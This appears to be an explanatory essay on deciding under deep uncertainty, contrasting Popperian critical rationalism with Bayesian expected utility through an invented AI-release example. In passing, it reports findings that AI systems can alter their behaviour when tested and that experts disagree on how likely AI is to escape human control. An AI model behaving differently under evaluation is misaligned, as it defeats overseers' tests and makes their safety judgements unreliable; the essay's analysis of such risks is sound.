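# Deciding under deep uncertainty: unrefuted plans or calibrated probabilities?

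## What is deep uncertainty, and what is the disagreement about?

People face deep uncertainty when they have to choose a course of action but do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of the possible outcomes or the model that would produce those probabilities. Governments face it when they set climate policy for the coming century, and a company can face it when it decides whether to release a powerful AI system. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts disagree about how a reasonable person should choose under deep uncertainty, and in particular about whether the missing probabilities matter.

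Critical rationalists follow the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that we reason by proposing ideas and eliminating errors, never by justifying ideas or making them probable. They look for what is wrong with a plan, and they act on one that has survived serious criticism with no objection left unanswered. Bayesians instead ask how likely a plan is to fail. They are named after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English clergyman behind a theorem for revising probabilities using evidence. They hold that a rational choice requires numerical probabilities, or at least implies them, even if the person choosing has never written them down.

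For most decisions, people can both look for faults in a plan and estimate how likely it is to fail. An engineer designing a road bridge can check the drawings for faults and look up how often bridges of that type have failed. The disagreement arises when there is no such record. Suppose testers have spent three months trying to break the safeguards of a new AI model, and the developer has repaired every flaw they found. A critical rationalist would ask whether any objection to the release plan still stands. If none does, and no rival plan has fared better, the critical rationalist sees no reason to wait for a probability. A Bayesian would reply that the company is risking a great deal on those safeguards and should say how confident it is in them, since a 1% chance of failure and a 20% chance may call for different decisions. To the critical rationalist, any such number seems made up, but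 the Bayesian thinks the release plan already assumes some probability of failure, which nobody has examined.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the distinction from which most later discussion starts. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he kept the word "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from past statistics. His example of the statistical kind is the champagne trade. Some bottles burst, but the share that bursts hardly changes for any one producer, so the loss is a fixed cost that the customer pays for along with the labour. Similarly, nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but a fire insurer can turn the hazard into a predictable expense by covering a great many buildings.

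Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Knight wanted to explain why some businesses earn more than their costs. He argued that only unmeasurable uncertainty can explain this, because a hazard that a business can measure becomes one more cost, and competition deals with it like any other cost.

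John Maynard Keynes (1937) reached a similar view through examples in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, as were the price of copper twenty years ahead and the time at which a new invention would become obsolete. On such matters, he wrote, "We simply do not know." Keynes's examples differ by degree, whereas Knight's terms suggest two separate categories. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating measurable risk as the special case, with most knowledge lying along a scale of uncertainty.

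The term "deep uncertainty" belongs to a later, more practical literature. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, applied it to decisions in which analysts lack, or the people involved dispute, any of the following:

- the conceptual model that relates the main driving forces to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model;
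- the value to put on the different outcomes.

Steven Popper, the second author, is not the philosopher. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same wording. The dispute between critical rationalists and Bayesians is about the model and the probabilities, so this report uses "deep uncertainty" in that narrower sense from here on, although disagreements about value will still come up.

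Definitions of deep uncertainty vary. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a paper on climate economics, lists "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as names that neighbouring literatures use for the same thing. The concepts are closely related, but the RAND definition includes disagreement, which Knight's does not. If ten experts each hold a firm but different probability, none of them feels uncertain, yet the committee that has to act on their conflicting numbers is still in deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, quote a stricter definition from an encyclopedia of operations research, which covers people who can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood. Someone who can say "the safeguards will more likely hold than fail" has more to go on, which can be enough to settle a decision.

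### Why the release of an AI system usually qualifies

Mogensen and Thorstad list artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, climate change and biotechnology among the threats whose long-run course is hard to forecast. The decision to release one particular AI system is a much smaller matter than the future of humanity, but several of its features make its consequences hard to forecast too.

Knight dealt with hazards by grouping similar cases, but new AI systems are hard to group, because a model that can do things no earlier model could do is not another case of the same kind. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew together the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI with the help of over 100 experts. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, they found that developers cannot reliably predict every capability that will emerge during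 training, and that tests before deployment often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports another of the findings, that systems can alter their behaviour to suit the context. If a model behaves differently under test, then test runs and ordinary conversations do not belong to one group, and a failure rate from the tests may not apply to ordinary use.

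Opponents also adapt, unlike hazards such as fire. People who want to misuse a model study its safeguards and share what works, so a failure rate measured in March may not hold for later attacks.

Finally, specialists disagree about the models needed to estimate the probability of disaster. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues caution that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Averaging the experts' estimates produces a single number but does not settle whose account of how this would happen is right.

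Not every part of a release decision is deeply uncertain. A developer with millions of logged conversations can count how often a chatbot wrongly refuses a harmless request, so that is risk in Knight's sense. The deep uncertainty is about rare and severe failures, of which the developer has few or no examples.

### Credence, calibration, expected utility, refutation

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is as likely to hold as to fail has a credence of 0.5 that it will hold. Knight observed a century ago that people express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, even when there will be only one trial, and then feel about it as they would about any other probability.

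Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single 70% forecast cannot show whether she is well calibrated. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

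The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet with a 10% chance of gaining 100 and a 90% chance of losing 5 has an expected utility of 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, if the amounts of money represent how much the bettor cares about them. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

To refute a claim is to show that it is false by finding something that conflicts with it. If a developer claims that a filter blocks every request for help with a certain poison, a tester who gets one answer through refutes that claim, but not the weaker claim that the filter blocks 99% of such requests. People refute a plan in a looser sense, by showing that it would not achieve its aim or would do so only with unacceptable drawbacks. Critical rationalists call a plan unrefuted when people have seriously criticised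 it and no criticism of this kind remains unanswered.

### Three questions that people confuse

People often object to probabilities of AI disaster by saying "You can't put a number on that." This can mean at least three things: that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless, that nobody can estimate it well, or that a good decision does not need it. These claims are independent, so a good argument for one often does not support the others.

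Whether the number means anything depends on what a probability is. If it is a frequency in a group of cases, then "the probability that this model's safeguards fail this year" has no obvious group to refer to. Knight recognised this difficulty. He wrote that everyone agrees the chance of a six is really one in six, but no one would confidently assert that a particular building's chance of burning on a particular day is "really" any definite value. The difficulty goes away if a probability is a credence, meaning how strongly somebody believes something. Knight illustrates the two readings with an urn that holds three red balls for every black one. A man who knows only that it holds both colours has to bet as if the chances were even, while a man who knows the proportions bets at three to one. Both are using the word "probability" correctly, but the second man has better information.

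Someone can accept that a probability is meaningful and still doubt that anyone knows what it is. Lempert and colleagues argued this about the long-term future. They said that no one can know the likelihood of the events that may shape it most, and that interviewing experts more carefully does not help, because experts consistently underestimate the chance that they will be surprised. They also worried that parties to a dispute will pick the subjective probabilities that favour the policy they already want. Both points apply to AI, but less strongly, because Lempert and colleagues were writing about policy that looks 25 to 100 years ahead, while a release decision may depend on what happens in the next six months. Forecasters can find out whether they were right over that period, and how good their estimates are is an empirical question.

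The remaining question is whether a good decision needs a probability at all. Knight and Keynes, who founded the subject, give the sceptics less support than one might expect. Knight held that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act. He added that an intelligent person hardly ever treats a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. A release that could end in catastrophe looks more like that exception. Keynes thought that the need to act compels people to behave "exactly as" if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results, though he plainly regarded the calculation as a pretence. Bayesians go further and argue that consistent choice implies probabilities even if the calculation is a pretence.

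Planners who work on deep uncertainty mostly deny that they need probabilities, though they do not reject expected utility everywhere. Lempert and colleagues accept that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for choice when its assumptions hold, but object that they do not hold for long-term policy. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), Lempert says his method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. His *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) argues that relying on predictions can damage trust and get in the way of good decisions. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the same approach for AI, with policies designed to do tolerably well across thousands of scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether such methods owe their appeal to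 probabilities that their users have left unstated, which would support the Bayesian view that probabilities are needed.

A person can also believe that one-off probabilities are meaningful, that nobody can estimate the one in question well, and that we need it to make the decision anyway. These beliefs are uncomfortable to hold together but consistent, and many people who work at AI companies may hold them.

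### An invented release decision

An invented example makes the disagreement clearer. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real system. A developer can release a model to everyone (full release), release it to a limited group under closer watch (staged release), or withhold it (hold). The safeguards either work or fail, and p is the probability that they fail. Payoffs are in arbitrary units of utility, and holding has a payoff of zero.

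| Option | If safeguards hold | If safeguards fail | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1000 | 100 − 1100p |
| Staged release | 60 | −80 | 60 − 140p |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the definition. For full release it is 100 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p, or 100 − 1100p. At p = 1%, full release scores 89, staged release 58.6 and holding 0, so full release is best. At 10% the scores are −10, 46 and 0, and staged release is best. At 50% they are −450, −10 and 0, and the developer should hold.

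Each switching point is the probability p at which two options have equal expected utility. Full and staged release tie when 100 − 1100p = 60 − 140p, so p = 1/24, or about 4.2%. Staged release and holding tie when 60 − 140p = 0, so p = 3/7, or about 42.9%. Full release is therefore best below 4.2%, staged release between 4.2% and 42.9%, and holding above 42.9%.

The developer therefore needs to know only which band p falls in. An adviser who puts the chance of failure at 5% and another who puts it at 40% should both vote for staged release, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. Someone who is sure only that the safeguards are more likely to work than to fail knows that p is under 50%, and in nearly all of that range some kind of release is better than holding back. Mistakes close to a switching point also lose little expected utility. If p is 4% and the developer chooses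 staged release, the loss is 1.6 units. Choosing full release when p is well above 4.2% loses much more, because each further percentage point puts it another 9.6 units behind staged release.

Disagreement between advisers matters more when their estimates fall on opposite sides of an edge of the band. Estimates of 2% and 8% are closer together than 5% and 40%, but they lead to different choices. The edges also depend on the payoffs, and people may disagree about those just as sharply. If a failure after full release caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, full release would be best only below about 0.4%, and a developer would need far stronger evidence to justify it. The example also uses the same p for both kinds of release, although a staged release reaches fewer users and so may give attackers fewer chances. It leaves out whatever the developer would learn from a staged release before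 deciding on a full one.

A critical rationalist can accept the arithmetic but disagree about how to use it. The table shows, without a value for p, that one failure of full release wipes out the gains of ten successes. The critical rationalist treats this as a flaw that supporters of the plan have to answer. A Bayesian will say that the criticism has force only because failure isn't extremely unlikely, and that nobody would call it a flaw if the chance were one in a million. The critical rationalist may answer that "above 4.2%" is still a claim about a probability, and that a range with no evidence behind it is no better founded than a single number.

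## How does a critical rationalist choose a plan?

A critical rationalist who declines to estimate the chance that the safeguards will fail still has to decide what to do with the model. Popper developed his philosophy mainly for science, where a researcher can leave a question open for years. He later applied it to practical decisions, and his followers have tried to turn his brief advice into a method.

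### Popper and the best-tested theory

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that however many white swans people have seen, it does not follow that the next one will be white, or even that it will probably be white. Popper (1953, 1974), in *The Problem of Induction*, agreed, but added that if we accept a report of one black swan, the law that all swans are white is false. Observation can therefore refute a general theory, although it can never prove one or make it probable. Popper used "corroboration" for a report of how well a theory has stood up to severe tests so far. A well-corroborated theory is still a guess, and physicists replaced Newton's mechanics even though it had passed more tests than any theory before it.

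Someone who has to act cannot leave the question open, because doing nothing is also a choice. Popper distinguished between relying on a theory and preferring it as a basis for action. He thought we should rely on no theory, since nobody can show that any theory is reliable, but that we should prefer the best-tested one when we act. His reason was that critical discussion had picked it out as the best so far, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. But he said there can be no good reasons for expecting the choice to turn out well.

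Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Salmon objected in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that the best decision depends on predicting what will happen. Frederick accepts the rest of Popper's theory of knowledge, but in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) he thinks Popper should have said only that we may act on the best-tested theory or against it. Scientists act against a theory whenever they try to refute it. Edison acted against the unanimous opinion of scientists when he set out to make his electric light, and he succeeded. Frederick adds that there are many ways to challenge Galileo's law of falling bodies without jumping out of a tenth-storey window. Similarly, an AI developer with doubts about its safeguards can test them in a laboratory, which is much safer than releasing the model to everyone and waiting to see what happens.

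### Theories rule plans out

David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick who studied under Popper, argues in *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) that we use theories to eliminate courses of action, not as a basis for acting. He thinks the question "which theory should we act on?" is misleading. An engineer can use mechanics to rule out many bridge designs, but mechanics does not determine which bridge she should build. On this view, people use theories to criticise the plan itself.

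Popper took up the suggestion and credited it to Miller. He asked readers to forget which theory they were using and to criticise the proposal itself as hard as they could, whether it was to do something, to avoid doing it, or to do nothing. He argued that good critics will draw on the best-tested theories available, so a proposal that ignores those theories will not survive, and that if one proposal remains, it is rational to adopt it. Popper expected someone to ask why critics should use, for example, modern medicine and not phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. He replied that choosing a method of criticism is itself a practical decision, so we should choose methods that have also survived severe criticism. He admitted that this starts an infinite regress but called it harmless.

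Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, says that a larger stock of unrefuted laws leaves fewer courses of action open. Inventing the plans is separate work. Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, quotes the engineer Henry Petroski, who wrote in 2010 that the basic science of fuel cells had been known for over a century without showing anyone how to mass-produce an efficient one. To show that a great theorist may not see what his theory makes possible, Miller also describes how Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who proposed the nuclear theory of the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Rutherford's case also shows that elimination can go wrong, because he ruled out something that engineers later built.

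Some plans for releasing an AI system fail in the way Miller describes. Suppose a developer plans to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and to recall them if anything goes wrong. Other people will have made copies that the developer cannot recall, so we can refute the plan without estimating a probability. If every bad plan could be refuted this clearly, and exactly one plan survived, Miller would say that we should follow it. But Miller, who told an audience in 2007 that "we know much less than we think," thinks this rarely happens.

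### Aspirin, macaroons and lost suitcases

Miller describes three situations in which elimination alone does not settle the choice, and calls them ignorance, uncertainty and risk. He uses "uncertainty" for cases where one option has survived serious criticism and others have received none, which is not Knight's meaning. His "risk" is closer to Knight's, since it covers options whose past success rates we know. He adds that people are uncertain, in the everyday sense, in all three.

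In a state of ignorance, no proposal has survived criticism, so all anyone can do is invent new ones and try them. Miller therefore recommends trial and error. This is reasonable advice for a cook with a new oven, but it is reasonable for an AI developer only if someone can recover from the errors.

Miller's example of uncertainty is a person with a headache who can take aspirin, which doctors have tested thoroughly, or eat mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tested as a cure. Almost everyone would take the aspirin. Miller finds this awkward to explain, because choosing aspirin on the grounds that it has worked before looks much like the induction that Popper rejected. Critical rationalism does not require the sufferer to reject either remedy. Miller advises criticising all the alternatives, and he suspects that biochemistry would soon rule out the macaroons. He also observes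 that people usually want a remedy that is good enough, so someone whose headache has gone may not care whether an untried cure would have had fewer side effects.

If a developer's testers spend three months attacking the plan for full release, and the developer gives staged release only an afternoon's thought, the failure to refute full release does not show that it is the better plan, because the developer examined it much more closely. Miller's remedy is to spend comparable effort on the other plans, but that takes time, and he gives no rule for when to stop. In his 2014 paper, Miller says that common sense favours the option people have examined, and asks whether a follower of Popper can endorse that judgement. He thinks this question and the parallel one about risk may be the hardest that critical rationalists face.

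For risk, Miller supposes that aspirin clears 99% of headaches and macaroons clear 2%. Both treatments have been thoroughly tested, and both sometimes work. He asks whether choosing the macaroons would be irrational. Long-run success rates may help someone who gets headaches every week, but they do not help with a one-off decision. As Miller says, today's headache may be among the 2% that macaroons clear. If aspirin always worked, we could deduce that it would work today, but we can deduce nothing about today from a 99% success rate. He regards frequencies as rather poor information because they do not yield predictions.

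Miller then tries to justify the ordinary preference through insurance. A traveller who has insured a suitcase can plan as if it will arrive, because the insurer will pay if it doesn't. In principle, she could buy a policy that pays out if the suitcase does arrive, and plan as if it will be lost. To add figures to his argument, suppose that one suitcase in a hundred goes missing and that either policy pays 100. An insurer that wants only to break even will charge 1 for cover against loss and 99 for cover against arrival. A prudent traveller who wants something definite to plan around will buy the cheaper policy, and so assume that the more frequent outcome will happen. If the same insurer covered headache cures, it would charge 1 to insure against the failure of aspirin and 98 to insure against the failure of macaroons.

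The argument is ingenious, but it seems to bring back the expected values it was meant to replace. The insurer calculates each premium by multiplying the payout by the frequency of loss, so a traveller who follows the prices is relying on the insurer's expected value. The insurer also has to assume that suitcases will keep disappearing at about the same rate. The argument also does little to help a developer with a new AI model, because no insurer has a record of similar cases from which to set the premium, and money would not make up for a catastrophe. Miller himself admitted to "grave doubts" about the argument and ended his lecture by asking his listeners to explain why it was mistaken.

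Miller also said in 2007 that critical rationalism had no well-developed account of practical decision, especially under risk or uncertainty, and in his 2014 paper he conceded that Bayesians were ahead in this respect. *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"*, an article on his two main books, goes further, arguing that his refusal to allow good reasons for an action is too radical and makes his view unacceptable as an account of rational decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly concludes that versions of critical rationalism like Miller's take away steering mechanisms that rational thought needs.

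### Why small, reversible steps

The most definite practical advice from critical rationalists is Miller's recommendation to act piecemeal, above all in social affairs. He says the best proposals are those that people can withdraw and whose unwanted consequences they can also remove. His reason is that practical mistakes are harder to get rid of than theoretical ones, and some are irreversible. A scientist can put forward a bold theory, find that it is false and drop it, usually without doing much harm, so many errors are tolerable in science.

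Critical rationalists give this advice because they expect to be wrong and rely on finding and correcting mistakes. If a plan would leave people unable to correct a mistake, they count that against it even before anyone has estimated how likely the mistake is. Small steps also make it easier to find the cause when something goes wrong, because people have made only one change.

Withdrawing a plan is often much easier than removing its consequences. A developer can shut off access to a model within minutes, but if a user has already obtained instructions for making a poison, the developer cannot get them back. A staged release is reversible only to the extent that closer monitoring catches trouble before it does much harm. Holding a model back is not fully reversible either. The developer can release it next year, but people will have gone without its benefits this year. Since every option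 causes some loss that cannot be undone, critics have to decide which losses matter most, and the reversibility principle provides no method for doing so.

### Creating options

Miller mostly writes as if the proposals were already available. David Deutsch, a physicist and follower of Popper, thinks that most of the work is coming up with them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he criticises the usual picture of decision-making, in which a person selects from a list of options according to a fixed formula. He says that this happens only at the end, and that the central part of a decision is creating new options and modifying or abandoning old ones. Vaden Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* quotes the passage at length.

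Deutsch also rejects the idea that a rational person weighs the evidence for each option. He cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining several people's rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Deutsch treats each piece of evidence in a person's mind as a voter and concludes that weighing evidence is subject to the same impossibility. However, the rankings in Arrow's theorem don't include how strongly each voter feels. A Bayesian gives each piece of evidence a numerical strength, so it is not obvious that the theorem applies. Deutsch proposes instead that choosing an option means choosing the explanation of why it is best. Good explanations are hard to find, and he thinks a person who finds one has usually refuted the alternatives in the process and no longer feels tempted by them.

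Masrani, a machine-learning researcher who works on Bayesian methods but objects to credences that no data constrain, turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Think of possible actions, and of arguments that each would lead to good results.
2. Criticise each action as much as possible, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat both steps for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, adding new ideas along the way.
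4. Choose the action that best survives, and if more than one survives, keep going.

Masrani allows expected utility in this procedure. A low expected value is one criticism of an action, and he thinks it's a perfectly good one when the options, outcomes and values are clearly defined and the decision comes up many times, as in the games used to train AI systems. In other cases he would rather look for better options. When a friend asked him whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time or take a leave of absence, and whether changing something about the job would solve the problem. He did this instead of comparing the value of staying with the value of leaving.

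The release example shows how much a new option can be worth. If nobody had thought of staged release, the developer would have to choose between full release and holding. Both have an expected utility of zero when 100 − 1100p = 0, at a failure probability of about 9.1%, so the developer might argue for weeks about whether the true figure was 8% or 10%. Staged release scores about 47 at the same probability, so thinking of it is worth far more than settling the argument. Bayesians can accept this, since they can add an option to the table as soon as somebody suggests it, but calculating expected utilities for the options already there won't produce a new one.

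Masrani's last step leaves a difficulty, because a deadline may arrive while two plans are still unrefuted. *Popperian Decision making* (2011), a LessWrong post, proposes the stricter rule that when several ideas survive, all of them fail, because each should have included an explanation of what was wrong with its rivals. Under this rule, people who still have to act should consider a less ambitious proposal, such as "I need to do something, so I will do A", to which the earlier criticisms don't apply. This is sensible if the remaining plans are two similar staged releases, but if they are full release and holding, it is close to picking one at random.

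The first person to comment on the post raised the deeper objection that the instruction to criticise ideas leaves everything important unexplained. The commenter imagined two computers, one that accepts an idea only if it contains exactly five instances of the letter "e" and one that accepts it only if somebody has printed it on blue paper. The two could follow the whole procedure and settle on an idea that met both conditions. The procedure can be no better than the criticisms people put into it. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani answers a similar complaint by saying that criticism is not arbitrary. If you tell your family that you have taken up drinking and driving as a hobby, they will rightly object.

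### Running the release example

The developer has three proposals for solving the problem of bringing the model's benefits to people without causing unacceptable harm. Critics of full release point out that if the safeguards fail, the harm may spread before anyone notices, and the developer will be unable to undo it. Supporters might promise to repair each flaw as it appears, but attackers would keep what they had already learned. Supporters have no better answer, so a critical rationalist rejects full release.

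Holding is as open to criticism as any other plan, even if it is the cautious choice, because inaction is also an action. Its critics say it leaves the problem unsolved, since nobody receives the benefits and the developer learns nothing about how the safeguards work in ordinary use.

Staged release is open to criticism too, because someone in the limited group may pass on access, or staff may miss misuse. In response, the developer admits fewer users, checks their identities, and adds a rule that access stops at the first serious breach. A failure could still do harm, but on a scale the developer thinks it can contain. If nobody finds a further objection, the revised plan is the unrefuted one.

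The reasoning seems sound and doesn't mention a probability, but its main objection to full release still depends on how likely failure is, so the Bayesian's earlier reply applies. If the probability of failure were one in a million, full release would score almost exactly 100 and staged release almost exactly 60, even though a failure would be just as hard to undo. Irreversibility was therefore decisive only because everyone considered failure a realistic possibility.

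A critical rationalist could reply, as Popper did, that there are infinitely many possible disasters and most are not worth bothering about because we can do nothing about them. That test does not rely on likelihood, but it excludes too few disasters. A company could build its data centre to withstand a meteorite, and none does because a strike is so unlikely. A better reply is that the critics of full release can explain how the failure would happen. Testers have already found flaws in these safeguards, and attackers share their methods. The developer can investigate that explanation and perhaps refute it, which it cannot do with a bare number. However, engineers can also explain exactly how all of an airliner's engines might fail at once, and people still fly. An explanation shows that a failure is possible, but critics also need some idea of whether it is likely enough to matter.

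The critical rationalists' own examples also depend on judgements of likelihood. Most drunk drivers get home without an accident, so the family's criticism depends on drink making a crash much more likely, as well as on how bad a crash would be. Masrani also discusses a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a president learns that an alien craft is about to land. Alexander says that a president who alerts the military and not the banana plantations must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replies that the president rejects the banana plan because it would accomplish nothing. But it would accomplish nothing only if the aliens do not want bananas, and the president is assuming they are very unlikely to want them.

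The case against holding also depends on likelihood. Leaving the problem unsolved is a fault if another plan has a fair prospect of solving it, but not if failure is likely enough to make holding the best option. A critic who ignored likelihood and compared only the worst outcomes would have to reject staged release too, since it can lose 80 and holding loses nothing. Other rules that ignore likelihood do favour staged release, but anyone who adopts one is choosing by a fixed formula, which Deutsch wanted to avoid.

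So the criticisms single out the option with the highest expected utility only if the probability of failure is between about 4% and 43%. The critics never stated that range and may never have thought of it. They needed only a much rougher judgement, such as "this could well go wrong, but it probably won't". A critical rationalist can state this judgement openly and treat it as one more conjecture. It would count against the conjecture if a tester broke the safeguards within an hour, or failed to break them after a year of serious effort. A Bayesian will still count it as a probability judgement, even though nobody has put a number on it.

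## Is acting on the best-surviving plan a hidden appeal to induction?

If testers attack a model's safeguards for a year and never break them, most people will expect the safeguards to hold after release. They are reasoning from cases they have seen to cases they have not, which philosophers call induction. Popper held that induction has no logical force, yet he advised people to act on whatever has best survived criticism. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this advice made no sense without induction.

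### Salmon's argument

Salmon begins with a bet on an aeroplane. A physicist told a boy holding a helium balloon that it would move forward when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet a miniature bottle of Scotch that the physicist was wrong, and lost. The boy wanted a prediction because he was curious, but the prediction also tested the theory that all loose objects in the cabin move backwards, and the bet depended on it. Scientists testing a theory can learn a lot from a false prediction, but someone who has bet on it loses the bet.

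Salmon's argument is about predictions that people act on. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Which action is best depends on what will happen, so people who have to act need predictions.
2. Reports of past observations imply nothing about the future. To get a prediction, people have to add a general claim, such as "these safeguards withstand attacks of this kind".
3. Testing removes the general claims that conflict with observation, but it leaves indefinitely many that fit everything seen so far and disagree about what comes next.
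4. A rational prediction therefore needs a rational ground for choosing one surviving claim over the others.
5. Popper's ground is corroboration. But he says that corroboration describes past performance only and has no predictive import.
6. So corroboration gives nobody a reason to prefer one surviving claim's predictions to another's.

Popper must therefore either accept that a good test record is a reason to expect good performance, which is induction, or concede that people have no reason to look at the record before they act. Salmon complained that Popper had given no rational basis at all for preferring what has tested well, not merely that he had failed to offer certainty.

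Popper replied that theories make predictions even though statements about their corroboration do not. Salmon answered with a notice that reads "No smoking, please". The notice predicts nothing, but it affects what happens in the room. Similarly, the rule "act on the best-corroborated theory" is not a prediction, but people who follow it use it to choose which predictions to act on, so they need some defence of the rule as a guide to the future.

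His most serious example is the first atomic pile, which scientists assembled under the stands of a stadium at the University of Chicago. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or whether it would engulf the city and perhaps the whole earth, because running the pile to find out could itself cause the disaster.

### Why so many claims and plans survive

Suppose the safeguards withstood every attack that testers made between January and the end of March. Three claims survive these tests: that the safeguards withstand attacks of these kinds, that they withstand such attacks only until the end of March, and that they withstand such attacks only from the developer's own testers. All three imply the same test results. Another month without a failure would eliminate the second claim, but the claim that the safeguards fail after the end of April would fit the new results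 as well as the first claim does.

Unrefuted plans multiply in the same way. Nobody has refuted a plan to release the model only to people whose surnames begin with K, or a plan to release it at the next full moon. Critical rationalists can exclude these plans because nobody has tested them with serious criticism. But that justifies excluding them only if surviving criticism is evidence of how a plan will turn out. Otherwise, the developer prefers the plan its staff criticised for three months only out of habit.

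*Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a post on a blog about critical rationalism, offers a partial answer. In the comments, Alan Forrester, who defends the post, says that a theory must fit the facts, be easy to criticise, and explain the thing it is about. He rejects "Poseidon causes the sea to be rough" because it doesn't explain how Poseidon does this. The claim that the safeguards will fail in April can be rejected for the same reason, since nobody can say what would change at the end of March. This helps by removing the claims that seem silly, but it does not remove the claim that the safeguards will fail against outsiders. That claim has a good explanation, since there are more outsiders, they have more time, and they share what works. Salmon could also ask why anyone should expect well-explained claims to predict better than unexplained ones, if not from experience.

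Another commenter, Peter D Jones, suggested that a follower of Popper needs only one conjecture, that past regularities will continue, and can then use induction as freely as anyone else. Forrester replied that the conjecture is false because many regularities people had noticed, including Newton's mechanics, did not continue. He is right that some apparent regularities break down, but the developer only needs this one to continue, and knowing that some do not doesn't help it decide whether this one will.

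### "Nothing more rational"

Popper's defence was that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. John Watkins, a follower of Popper at the London School of Economics, gave a similar answer in 1968. He imagined someone who has to act on one of two incompatible hypotheses when the stakes are the same either way. He thought it would be rational to choose the better corroborated one, because the person "has nothing else to go on".

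Salmon pointed out that the person could choose in other ways, such as tossing a coin or picking the hypothesis with fewer letters or the one that comes first alphabetically. If Watkins meant that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, he was assuming what he had to show, since the failure of every other method would not make this one rational. Salmon thought Popper's version had the same fault, because if no method of prediction is more rational than any other, then none is more rational than believing fortune cookies.

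Salmon is right that calling a method unsurpassed gives no one a reason to expect it to work. But he does not show how to justify induction either. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* argues that any justification would need premises that themselves need justifying, and so on without end. If so, Salmon and Popper face the same difficulty. That is some comfort to critical rationalists, but it gives no reason to prefer critical rationalism, and people who use induction at least admit that they rely on the past.

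Several of Popper's sympathisers came to feel the difficulty. Watkins, in *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction* (put online in 2009), recalls leaving a conversation at a 1983 conference because he was "due to solve the problem of induction at 2.15". As the title suggests, he later thought he had not quite succeeded. Frederick quotes Elie Zahar, who wrote in 1997 that theoretical scientists need not judge how laws will perform in future, but that in technology "the notion of reliability remains unavoidable". Frederick thinks Zahar was asking for something nobody can have. But a company that releases an AI system is engaged in technology, and its customers will ask whether the system is reliable.

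### Reasonable to believe, but not justified

Alan Musgrave, who learned critical rationalism from Popper, thinks Salmon's objection depends on an assumption we should reject. Musgrave, in *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction*, traces Hume's sceptical conclusion to the premises that induction is invalid and that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. He accepts the first premise but rejects the second.

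In *Responses*, Musgrave (2006) explains this by distinguishing the act of believing something from the thing believed. People who have tried hard to refute a claim and failed have a reason to believe it for the time being, but they have not shown that it is true, or even that it is more likely true than not. His example is children who believe in Santa Claus because their parents told them about him. It is reasonable for them to believe this and to leave out supper for him on Christmas Eve, although he does not exist.

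The distinction is useful when people look back on a decision. If the safeguards fail after release, a board that had searched hard for faults may still have acted reasonably. But before the release, the board wants to know whether to expect a failure. Musgrave can tell its members that they have a reason to believe the safeguards will hold, but not that the safeguards are likely to hold, because on his account a reason to believe a claim does not show that it is probable.

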